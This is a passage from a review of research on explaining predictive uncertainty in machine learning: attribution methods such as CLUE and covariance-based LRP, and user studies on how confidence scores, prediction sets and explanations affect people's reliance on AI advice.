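The strongest of these results is almost true by definition, because if a case's nearest neighbours have mixed labels, a training example with a different label must be nearby. A close counterfactual also isn't necessarily useful. One that lowers a patient's predicted risk from 51% to 49% changes the classification but hardly improves the patient's prospects.

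The evidence for withholding explanations is thinner. The researchers show the most uncertain case from a dataset of glass samples and another from a set of handwritten digits, and in both the explanation makes little sense. They don't report how often the rule would discard good explanations or keep bad ones. The rule also needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty that rises for unfamiliar cases, and Young's proof about disagreement between models showed that this isn't guaranteed. A system that withholds an explanation should also flag the prediction as doubtful, since both come from a model that lacks relevant data.

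### How seldom researchers have tested this with people

Zhu and colleagues report no user study, so we don't know whether their rule helps anyone decide. Most of the 46 papers that Löfström and colleagues reviewed also overlooked users. They found that Bayesian methods were the most common way to estimate uncertainty, with 17 papers, and that work since 2024 has moved towards calibration and conformal methods. Researchers often measured how wide the intervals were and how often they contained the right value.

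Slack and colleagues included 31 people with a background in computer science in their study, but showed none of them an interval. The researchers hid the parts of digit images that an explanation had marked as important and asked people to name the digit. People made more errors when the hidden parts came from BayesLIME explanations (30.7%) than from LIME explanations (25.7%), which suggests that BayesLIME found more informative parts. The reported standard errors and p-value are inconsistent, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference is. The study tested whether uncertainty estimates can help software select a better explanation, not whether people make better decisions when they see those estimates.

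Löfström and colleagues also leave open whether users should be more wary of an explanation when the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Zhu and colleagues' rule withholds explanations only for epistemic uncertainty, which implies that it calls for more caution. That is reasonable if the main danger is that the model has never seen similar cases, but an unstable attribution could also mislead someone about a familiar kind of case.

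## Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

The inspector's score of 61 ± 6.3 is doubtful, but the ± doesn't show where the doubt comes from. An uncertainty attribution divides it among the inputs. For today's score, each reading's share of the variance of 40 can stand beside its ordinary contribution:

| Reading | Contribution to the score | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| a | +12 | 36 |
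| b | +3 | 0 |
| c | −4 | 4 |

Reading a comes first in both columns, but a reading can contribute to one column and not the other. Reading b raises the score by 3 points without adding any uncertainty. If reading c had been 0 today, it would have contributed nothing to the score, but its error would still have added 4 units of variance.

### Choosing what to measure again

Suppose the inspector measures a again with a perfect instrument and gets 2 again. The only remaining error is ± 2 points from c, so the probability that the true score exceeds 55 rises from 0.83 to above 0.99. Remeasuring c instead, also with an unchanged reading, raises it only to 0.84. The inspector needs a probability of 0.9 to act, so only the new measurement of a would be enough. The total error of ± 6.3 does not show which input to remeasure.

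A new measurement may give a different value. We can use the earlier payoffs to calculate what a measurement is worth by averaging over the values it might give. If the inspector has no other information about the readings, an exact measurement of a is worth about 0.66 per case, and one of c about 0.05. If measuring a costs much more than measuring c, c could still be the better choice.

A reading isn't worth taking again just because it accounts for a large share of the variance. If the score were 90, a would still account for nine tenths of the variance, but no plausible error could bring the true score below 55, so taking either reading again would waste time.

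An uncertainty attribution sometimes adds little to an ordinary explanation, because the same input can drive both the prediction and its uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on size to predict house prices. If a house is far larger than any in the training data, its size both drives the prediction and makes it uncertain. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network that corrects gyroscope readings, where the y-axis gyroscope had the most influence on both the correction and its predicted uncertainty.

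The inspector's doubt comes from measurement error, but most research on uncertainty attribution deals with doubt that comes from the model or the outcomes. Even a method based on Shapley values might divide up any of several quantities. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists, among others, the model's errors, the width of its prediction interval, and the variance of its output when the inputs vary slightly. The last is closest to the inspector's calculation. Readers of an uncertainty attribution therefore need to know which kind of doubt it covers.

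### Finding a change that would make the model confident

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced one of the earliest methods for explaining why a prediction is uncertain. Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) finds a small change to a case that would make the model confident about it. They developed it for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

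CLUE also needs a *generative model*, which compresses a case into a short code z and rebuilds a realistic case from that code. The software looks for the code that minimises

L(z) = H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where x₀ is the original case, x(z) is the case rebuilt from z, H is the model's uncertainty about the rebuilt case, and d is its distance from the original. The search starts from the code for the original case and adjusts it in small steps, at most 35 times. The output is a similar case that the model finds less doubtful, and the differences between the two cases are the explanation. For one unclear handwritten digit, the result was a plausible digit with a corrected lower part.

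When Antorán and colleagues searched without the generative model, changing the pixels directly in whichever direction reduced uncertainty fastest, they got what looked like noise, yet the network was confident about it. But a poor generative model may rebuild a tidier copy of the case, which lowers the uncertainty before the search begins. The explanation then highlights details that the generative model couldn't reproduce. A case can also have several good counterfactuals, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to produce a set of them.

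A counterfactual doesn't necessarily show which input to measure. With today's errors, the inspector would reach the required probability of 0.9 if a were 2.35 instead of 2. Raising b from 1 to 1.7 would have the same effect, but b is the only reading the inspector knows exactly, so measuring it again wouldn't help.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on graduate students in machine learning, in four groups of ten. For each question, the students saw one case the model was uncertain about and a second it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The groups differed only in how the researchers had chosen the second case.

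| Source of the "certain" case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| One step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large, although the answers weren't fully independent because each person answered 18 questions. The study shows that people could use these explanations to predict when a model would be uncertain. The participants made no decisions about the cases, so it doesn't show whether the explanations improve decisions.

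### Comparing the explanations of several models

When several models disagree about a case, their explanations can show which inputs they disagree about. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start with a collection of trained networks and an ordinary method of feature attribution. They explain each network's output separately, then calculate how the contributions vary together across the networks:

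s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here s² is the variance of the networks' outputs, eᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and Cov is the covariance across networks. The covariance is positive if two contributions tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. When i and j are the same feature, it is the variance of that feature's contribution. If each network's contributions add up to its output, the whole table of covariances adds up to s², so the method has its own form of additive completeness.

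Suppose that two models both give the inspector a score of 61, starting from the same reference of 50:

| | From a | From b | From c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +14 | +3 | −6 | 61 |
| Model 2 | +10 | +3 | −2 | 61 |

The contributions from a and c each have a variance of 4. Their covariance of −4 appears twice in the table, once for each order of the pair. The total is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, which is correct because the models agree on the score.

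A table with a cell for every pair of features is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it to one number per feature. The *diagonal* summary keeps only the variance of each feature's own contribution. The *marginal* summary also divides each covariance equally between its two features. In this example, the diagonal summary gives a and c 4 units of doubt each, even though there is no disagreement about the score, while the marginal summary gives them zero.

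The same thing can happen with real networks. In Laberge and colleagues' five networks, the variances of the four features' SHAP values add up to about 1.0, but the variance of the networks' outputs was at most 0.3. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to divide the credit between features. An analyst who saw only the SHAP variances might collect more data to resolve a disagreement that hardly affects the prediction.

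Despite this, the diagonal did better in Bley and colleagues' tests. They replaced features one at a time, starting with the one assigned the largest share of the uncertainty, and recorded how quickly the uncertainty fell. Averaged over seven datasets, the area under the resulting curve was 0.269 for the diagonal and 0.284 for the marginal summary, where lower is better. Both versions used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. Applying LRP directly to the variance scored 0.288, so the gain from the covariance method was modest.

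The method can show which training data to collect. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, using no pictures of people in glasses. They then trained the networks further on the missing pictures, which raised accuracy on the whole test set from 97.9% to 98.2%. For the 100 test images of people in glasses where uncertainty fell most, the explanations had correctly identified the glasses as a main source of the original uncertainty. The researchers knew the cause in advance, so this was an easier problem than diagnosing an unexplained weakness.

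In another example, the covariances between features were useful in themselves. Ten networks forecast German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. Their disagreement came partly from the combination of high renewable production and low demand around midnight. This led the researchers to examine the difference between demand and renewable production, and they found that the networks disagreed more when this difference was low.

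The method only works on uncertainty that appears as disagreement between models, and Young proved that epistemic uncertainty doesn't always appear that way. The method can also miss an input whose value is zero, because LRP always gives it a contribution of zero. Bley and colleagues avoided this in the electricity study by feeding the networks four shifted versions of each input, so that at least one was always nonzero.

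### Explaining a predicted variance

Some outcomes are more variable for certain kinds of cases, and a network can learn to predict this variability. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), add a second output to a network that predicts a number. The first output is the prediction μ, and the new one is the variance σ² of the outcome around it. In the main stage of training, the software minimises

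Σ [ log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ² ]

where y is the actual outcome. A network that makes σ² too small pays heavily for its errors through the second term, and one that makes it too large pays through the first. The best value is the typical squared error for similar cases. Any ordinary explanation method can then explain σ² instead of μ. Its output is a list of shares, which can be negative if a feature makes the outcome more predictable.

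Iversen and colleagues tested their method on data they created, in which 70 features determined the average outcome and five others determined how noisy it was. The SHAP version of the method identified all five as the main sources of uncertainty, while SHAP values for the ordinary prediction missed them. In individual cases, 85% of the five features with the largest shares of the uncertainty were true sources of noise. This fell to 70% when the noise followed a more complicated pattern.

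CLUE scored 7% in both tests, the same as choosing five of the 75 features at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Antorán and colleagues meant CLUE only for uncertain cases. When Iversen and colleagues averaged the shares over the 200 most uncertain cases, CLUE's top five features included 85% of the true sources.

The choice of explanation method also matters. The researchers made images containing two digits, one that set the average outcome and one that set its spread. LRP assigned 94% of the uncertainty attribution to the correct digit, while integrated gradients spread it over both. The conditions were favourable for LRP because the network had separate parts for the average and the variance. On a dataset of only 1,599 red wines, disturbing the features with the largest shares of the attribution barely affected how well the predicted variance matched the model's errors,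 so those features were probably not the ones that mattered.

This method covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A large share for reading a could therefore call for a different response depending on where the attribution came from:

| What the attribution divides up | What a large share for a means | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Today's reading of a may be wrong by enough to matter | Measure a again |
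| Disagreement between models | The models treat a differently | Collect training cases with similar values of a |
| Predicted variance of the outcome | Outcomes vary more at this value of a | Look for other information, or allow a wider margin |

If the input a was also noisy in the training data, the predicted variance will include the effect of its usual error, but not the extra error from an unusually bad instrument today. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) instead gives each feature a share of the uncertainty equal to its reconstruction error, the gap between the recorded value and the value that a model rebuilds. A large gap is a good reason to check the record, because somebody may have mistyped a number, but the patient may also be unusual.

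### Whether added doubt reaches the attributions

Researchers have tested these methods in such different ways that it is hard to compare them. Schiller and colleagues propose a common set of eight metrics, which cover five properties:

| Property | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | How far uncertainty falls when the features with the largest shares are removed |
| Consistency | 2 | Whether repeated runs give similar shares, and a similar ranking |
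| Continuity | 1 | How much the shares change after a slight change in the input |
| Compactness | 1 | Whether a few features have most of the attribution |
| Conveyance | 3 | Whether added uncertainty shows up in the shares |

*Conveyance* is new, and it is the property that matters most to someone choosing what to check. To test it on data about wine, Schiller and colleagues moved one feature at a time to an extreme value, four standard deviations above its average. The feature should then move up the ranking of sources of doubt. They measured the change as

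(old rank − new rank) / old rank

so a feature that rises from eighth place to second scores 0.75. All the attributions came from the diagonal version of Bley and colleagues' method, combined with different ways of explaining each model.

Gradient-based methods and LRP scored between 0.70 and 0.72. These scores are close to perfect, since with 11 features, ranking the altered feature first every time would give an average of about 0.73. A version of SHAP with random sampling scored −0.50, and LIME scored −2.01. Random ranking would give about −0.65, so the SHAP ranking was little better than chance and LIME's was worse than chance.

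Schiller and colleagues expected sampling methods to do badly, because random variation between runs gets mixed up with disagreement between models. SHAP attributed almost equal shares of the uncertainty to each feature, and the features' ranking on one run had almost no relation to their ranking on the next. Yet SHAP scored best on continuity, so a study that used only that metric would have recommended it.

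The test itself may partly explain the near-perfect scores. Methods such as gradient × input multiply by the feature's value, so an extreme value tends to get a larger share automatically. When the researchers inverted the colours of small patches in images of handwritten digits, every method they tried had a negative score, and they couldn't tell whether the attributions or the metric was at fault. Their other conveyance metrics, which compare the shares with a first-order formula similar to the one for measurement error, had almost no correlation with the ranking test. So added epistemic uncertainty can show up in the attributions, but success on one dataset or metric is weak evidence of success on another.

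### When people see explanations of uncertainty

None of the eight metrics involves people, and *Explaining Uncertainty* (Schiller, 2025) lists evaluation with end users among the gaps in this research. In the most relevant experiment, on fact-checking, 208 people reviewed eight claims with help from a language model (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, *Show me the evidence*, 2026). The same study is a chapter in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

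For each claim, people saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which described how agreements and conflicts in the evidence had raised or lowered the model's certainty. Another group saw an explanation of the verdict. A control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

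| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the system (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdict (p = 0.164), in confidence or in trust. Over-reliance was slightly lower and under-reliance slightly higher when the uncertainty was explained. The three groups were correct, meaning they used a right verdict or declined a wrong one, about 70%, 68% and 69% of the time.

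Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones, which left little for an explanation of uncertainty to improve. People used verdicts more often when the stated certainty was high (63% of the time, compared with 47% when it was low), but paying attention to certainty couldn't help them detect mistakes. With a calibrated model, an explanation that drew attention to low certainty might have been more useful.

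Some of the explanations were also hard to follow. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, the uncertainty explanation cited the same headline both as a contradiction that raised the model's certainty and as an agreement that lowered it. One participant called some explanations "very contradictory and confused".

The clearest effect was that people who saw either kind of explanation opened all the evidence much less often than the control group, without making noticeably worse decisions. This could save effort, but it would be risky if the explanations misrepresented the evidence. Easy access to the evidence may explain why the groups performed similarly. In early trials, people had concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit.

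People who chose to do more research didn't have to say which fact they would check next. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an uncertainty attribution helps with a choice like the inspector's, between measuring a and measuring c. A direct test would let people pay for one extra piece of information and compare how often they chose the most valuable one with and without the attribution.

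## Showing uncertainty, explanations or both to decision-makers

The inspector could see today's result as "61", as "61 ± 6.3", as a list of contributions, or as some combination of these. Most experiments that compare such displays use simpler tasks, where people choose between two answers, such as whether somebody earns more or less than $50,000. These experiments usually show uncertainty as *confidence*, the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

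### Confidence without an explanation

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to classify individuals from census, credit or school records, for example by predicting whether a student would pass or fail. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its estimated probability. Each participant made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The model was right about 88%, 76% or 82% of the time, depending on the records.

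People who saw the prediction did much better than people with no help, and people who also saw the probability did slightly better still (p = 0.049). Marusich and colleagues plot the average scores without stating them, but their test statistics (9.91 and 2.36) imply that the probability added about a quarter as much accuracy as the prediction did. People who saw the probability took no longer to decide, and their confidence in their answers better indicated whether they were right.

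In a second experiment, with 600 people, some saw a single probability and others saw a range, drawn either as a needle on a scale or as a pattern of dots. The choice of display didn't affect accuracy. The researchers produced the range by Monte Carlo sampling with 100 noisy copies of each case, but the noise was artificial and didn't represent an estimate of measurement error.

Marusich and colleagues attribute the benefit to well-calibrated estimates, but their check on calibration is weak. They used the Brier score, which for a single prediction is

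B = (y − p)²

where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the predicted probability. They found that cases with low scores were nearly always ones the model got right. With two possible answers, this is almost automatic: the model is right when it gives the true answer a probability above 0.5, and B is then below 0.25. A model that was 99% confident every time would pass the same check. The gain in people's accuracy is better evidence that the probabilities were informative.

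Only 7 of the 148 people who were shown the probability did better than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who were shown just the prediction. Almost everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction, so much of the remaining loss came from rejecting good predictions.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, looked at what happens when stated confidence is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" followed a script and was right on exactly half of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

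Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label suited the advice (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when it didn't. In the mismatched cases, people who started out wrong were much more likely to stay wrong despite correct advice than to switch to the right answer. Switching was more common in the matched cases.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched cases "calibrated", which differs from the usual definition. A system that is right in nine out of ten high-confidence cases may be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but here the tenth case would count as miscalibrated. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, 8 had a matching label and 7 didn't, so the labels were barely better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that people act on confidence labels whether or not the labels are reliable. Everyone saw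 labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without them.

People also rated the advice as more useful when its confidence label was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87), but their ratings were similar for matched and mismatched labels (2.21 and 2.09).

### Sets and ranges of answers

A model can also show uncertainty by giving several answers. It might label a clear photograph "robin" and a blurred one "robin, thrush or blackbird". *Conformal prediction* sets the length of these lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. The software scores how poorly the right answer fits the model's output in each of a set of cases with known answers, then finds the cutoff that would have kept the right answer in 95% of them. For a new case, it lists every answer within the cutoff. The 95% is an average over new cases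 similar to those used to set the cutoff, so it may not hold for blurred photographs.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested lists of possible answers in a pre-registered experiment that measured accuracy and speed. A list could speed people up by narrowing the options or slow them down by giving them more to think about. The experiment compared two types of list that contained the right answer equally often, so any difference in results would come from how the lists expressed uncertainty. The paper's main conclusion is that conformal lists improve people's decisions.

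*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best use of a list, or prediction set, is not well defined, because the list doesn't rank its members or give their probabilities. The inspector couldn't tell from "hazard or no hazard" whether the probability of a hazard was 0.83, which is too low to act on, or 0.93, which is high enough. A list is more useful to someone with other knowledge, such as a birdwatcher who knows that thrushes don't visit that garden.

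For numbers, the equivalent of a list is a range. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, studied ranges in two experiments on house prices, with 80 people in each. People estimated a price, saw the AI's range, and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

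with the middle of the range as the advice. Someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and moves to $250,000 has a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, everyone saw ranges, but half of the participants learned that the uncertainty came from variability in house prices (aleatoric) and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge (epistemic). Reliance fell as the ranges widened, with a coefficient of −0.338, or about 0.1 for every 30 percentage points of extra uncertainty. The source of the uncertainty had no significant effect. The coefficients from Holstein and colleagues' statistical model give these weights:

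| First estimate | Stated source of uncertainty | Weight at 10% uncertainty | Weight at 60% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | House prices vary | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Outside the range | The AI lacks knowledge | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Inside the range | House prices vary | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Inside the range | The AI lacks knowledge | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Reliance seemed to fall faster when the AI lacked knowledge, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), and groups of 40 are too small to rule out a modest effect. Reliance depended much more on whether a person's first estimate was already inside the range. People whose estimate was inside it moved less than a third of the way to the middle, however wide the range was. The formula counts this as low reliance, though they had little reason to move.

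The second experiment compared a range alone with a range plus separate ratings, from very low to very high, for the two sources of uncertainty. Average reliance was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the ratings added, not a significant difference (p = 0.315). However, people who saw the ratings rejected advice outright more often when a rating was high. When both ratings were very high, the typical person ignored the advice completely.

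Holstein and colleagues measured reliance, not accuracy, so these results don't show whether anyone's estimates improved. In the first experiment, the midpoints of wider ranges were further from the true price, so it was sensible to rely less on wide ranges. But a person whose own guess was even further off would still have done better to follow the AI.

### Confidence compared with explanations

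*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is the best-known early comparison. In its first experiment, 72 people predicted whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Some participants also saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

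When people weren't told how confident the model was, they followed it about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they were told, they followed it more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy didn't improve. A second experiment replaced the confidence statement with a chart of Shapley values. People who saw the chart followed the model no more selectively than people who saw only its prediction, and their accuracy didn't improve either. Only nine people saw the chart, so this is weak evidence against explanations.

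Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with about 100 people per group. The tasks used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test. All the groups with AI support saw the model's confidence, so the experiment tested what explanations add to it. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlighted evidence for the answer scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks. The re-analysis by Guo and colleagues later found much the same for the reviews.

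The averages combine two opposite effects. Evidence for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance mainly on wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on wrong advice with *adaptive* explanations, which also showed evidence for the other answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with low-confidence advice, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

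Confidence went with high accuracy on the beer reviews but not in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that people could replace the model's doubtful answers with better ones only on the reviews. The beer model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was above the median, but on only 18 of the other 25. Suppose people followed it on the first 25 and used their own judgement on the rest, with their usual accuracy of 82%. Their total score would be

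(96% + 82%) / 2 = 89%

which is the score that people who saw the confidence actually achieved. The match is partly luck, since the reviews that confused the model were probably harder for people too, and nobody knows whether participants followed this rule. But it shows how confidence could help two equally good judges beat either one alone.

In the income task, people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so the best policy was to accept every prediction, and knowing the model's confidence couldn't improve on that. Zhang and colleagues also tried to give people an advantage by training a version of the model without marital status, the most important input. This made little difference, perhaps because the weaker model was still almost as accurate (83% versus 84% on ordinary test cases).

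Both experiments are limited as comparisons between showing confidence and showing explanations. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on very few people, and Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the model's answer without its confidence. Together they support the narrower conclusion that an explanation of a model's answer usually adds little accuracy when people already know how confident the model is.

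### Both aids together

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, asked whether explanations have benefits that don't show up in a comparison of accuracy. They used the same census records but raised the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. The number of participants is 120 in the abstract but 112 in the methods section. The smaller number fits the results better, because the 64.3% reported for one group matches 18 people out of 28, and four groups of 28 make 112.

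The four groups saw increasing amounts of information:

- The first saw only the model's prediction.
- The second also saw the model's confidence in that prediction.
- The third also saw the model's success rate for each income class.
- The fourth also saw two charts of SHAP values, one for the case at hand and one for the model overall.

No group saw explanations without confidence. Each person made 16 decisions, first alone and then with help. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on 75% of them, with equal numbers for each combination of high or low model confidence and high or low human confidence. They estimated human confidence from how sure people tended to be about similar cases.

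With help, every group except the one that saw only predictions significantly exceeded the model's 75% accuracy. But only the first two groups significantly improved on their own unaided accuracy. The other two started out more accurate, so they had less room to improve, and this makes the groups hard to compare.

The gains came mainly from cases in which the person was unsure and the model was confident, where accuracy rose significantly in three of the four groups. When people were confident and the model wasn't, they mostly kept their own answers and their accuracy hardly changed. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was significant only in the group with explanations. Papantonis and Belle suggest that explanations of confident predictions led people to over-rely on the model. That is plausible, but the significant fall is one result out of 16 comparisons, from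 28 people who each saw four such cases.

The record of how people changed their minds gives more detail:

| What people saw | Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | Right after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence | 37% | 67% |
| Also success rates | 45% | 58% |
| Also explanations | 34% | 59% |

With only two answers, every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. In the group that saw only predictions, 100 switches would correct about 70 mistakes and create 30, for a net gain of 40. In the group with explanations, the net gain would be about 17. This is partly because people in this group made fewer mistakes to begin with, so when they and the model disagreed, the model was more often wrong. Still, there is no sign that explanations helped people choose when to switch.

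The success rates may have been misleading. They were *recall* figures, meaning the share of people in an income class whom the model correctly places there. Papantonis and Belle discuss them as though they measured how often a prediction of that class is right, which can be very different. Suppose a model finds 50 of 100 high earners and wrongly adds 10 low earners. Its recall for high earners is 50%, but 83% of its "high earner" predictions are right. People who saw the success rates followed "more than $100,000" predictions 41% of the time when they were unsure and the model was confident, compared with 57% in the group that saw confidence alone. If people who saw the success rates misread them, they may have rejected good advice.

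Explanations had a much clearer effect on understanding. In a final test, people who had seen them did better than the prediction-only group at naming the model's most important features, predicting its output for a new person, and choosing a change that would alter the output. When asked which feature had mattered most for a particular person, 64.3% of the group with explanations answered correctly, while nobody in the other three groups did. Random guessing would have produced some correct answers, so people without attributions probably found the right answer unlikely.

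The group with explanations was no better at detecting the model's errors. A person can learn that a model relies heavily on marital status and still not know whether the model's prediction for a particular married clerk is right. To find an error, they need to know what clerks earn, which the attributions don't show.

### How sure people are of themselves

Papantonis and Belle also asked people to rate how much they had relied on the model. The ratings were about 13% lower when people were confident in their own answer, but only about 5% higher when the model was confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect on people's actual choices. Each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer cut their odds of switching to a conflicting answer by about 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a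 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

This helps if people are confident only when they have good reason to be. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, found that people are often confident without good reason. When asked to read handwritten digits that no more than 40% of a pilot group had read correctly, about two thirds said they were very confident in their answer. For restaurant and shop reviews that a pilot group had found hard to classify, 86% said they were very confident.

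AI support can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the 2026 experiment on calibrated reliance, people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose over these stages, but their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it. They could have done far better by accepting the AI's answers, which the researchers had told them were right about 76% of the time.

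A model's confidence can have the same effect. In the fact-checking experiment described in the previous section, Sun reports that people felt surer of their own decisions when the model's stated certainty was high, even though that certainty did not indicate whether the verdict was right. The difference was small (5.88 versus 5.68 on a seven-point scale, in the group without explanations), but it suggests that designers should ask people how sure they are before showing the model's confidence.

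### Whether explanations reveal uncertainty

The nine participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues showed no sign of inferring a model's confidence from its explanations. The researchers had thought they might, because in a doubtful case no feature may stand out in the chart. With an additively complete attribution, people could even add up the bars to recover the model's output, and with it the model's confidence. If explanations did make it obvious when a model was unsure, a separate statement of confidence would be unnecessary.

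Cau and colleagues tested the idea on far more people, 659 for the digits and 665 for the reviews. Each person made one decision with the model's answer and either no explanation or one of three kinds: similar examples, highlights on the digit or text, or a statement of the reasons for the answer. The researchers measured the model's epistemic uncertainty but didn't display it. They asked people who saw an explanation how confident the AI was.

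People described about 22% of the high-uncertainty cases and about 15% of the low-uncertainty cases as doubtful, so the explanations did very little to help them tell when the model's output was uncertain.

On digits, similar examples made people agree with the model more often than no explanation did, whether the model's uncertainty was low or high. When the model was confident but wrong, this extra agreement made people less accurate. Highlights on digits made people agree less often when the model's uncertainty was low and more often when it was high, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. On the reviews, all three kinds of explanation also increased agreement with uncertain predictions.

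The choice of images weakens the comparison between kinds of explanation, because each kind had its own digits, with only four at each level of model uncertainty. One unusually persuasive or confusing digit could have produced a difference that seemed to come from the explanation. The finding that people can't see a model's uncertainty in its explanations is more reliable, because it appeared in both tasks and fits Zhang and colleagues' result.

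An explanation can instead include uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount, or a large amount. Both amounts improved people's sense of when the system was reliable and had a favourable effect on mental effort. These two factors statistically accounted for effects on appropriate reliance. The larger amount didn't make the system seem more transparent, so Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate one.

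This is some of the most relevant evidence for doctors, but the explanation of why the approach worked is tentative. The researchers randomly assigned the amount of information, but not people's mental effort or their sense of the system's reliability, so those could be correlated with appropriate reliance without causing it. For example, people who find diagnosis easy may both feel less strain and rely on advice more wisely.

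### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because the stated confidence was worth following in some and not in others. Bansal and colleagues corrected their model's confidence scores before using them, and Zhang and colleagues checked that theirs matched how often the model was right. Fregosi and colleagues' labels were close to useless overall, and the fact-checking experiment was designed so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. An average over all these experiments would be a poor guide to confidence scores in general.

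Calibration isn't enough, though, because Zhang and colleagues' well-calibrated scores still didn't improve accuracy. It also matters how good people are compared with the machine:

| Experiment | People alone | Machine alone | People shown the machine's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 82% | 84% | Better than either alone |
| Papantonis and Belle | About 75% | 75% | Better than either alone |
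| Zhang and colleagues | 65% | 75% | No clear gain from confidence |

The pattern makes sense, though three experiments can't establish a rule. When people are about as good as the machine overall, they can often do better than it on the cases it is unsure about. When they are worse on all kinds of cases, showing them the machine's confidence can help only by leading them to follow it more, as may have happened with Marusich and colleagues' participants. That raises people's scores towards the machine's score but not above it.

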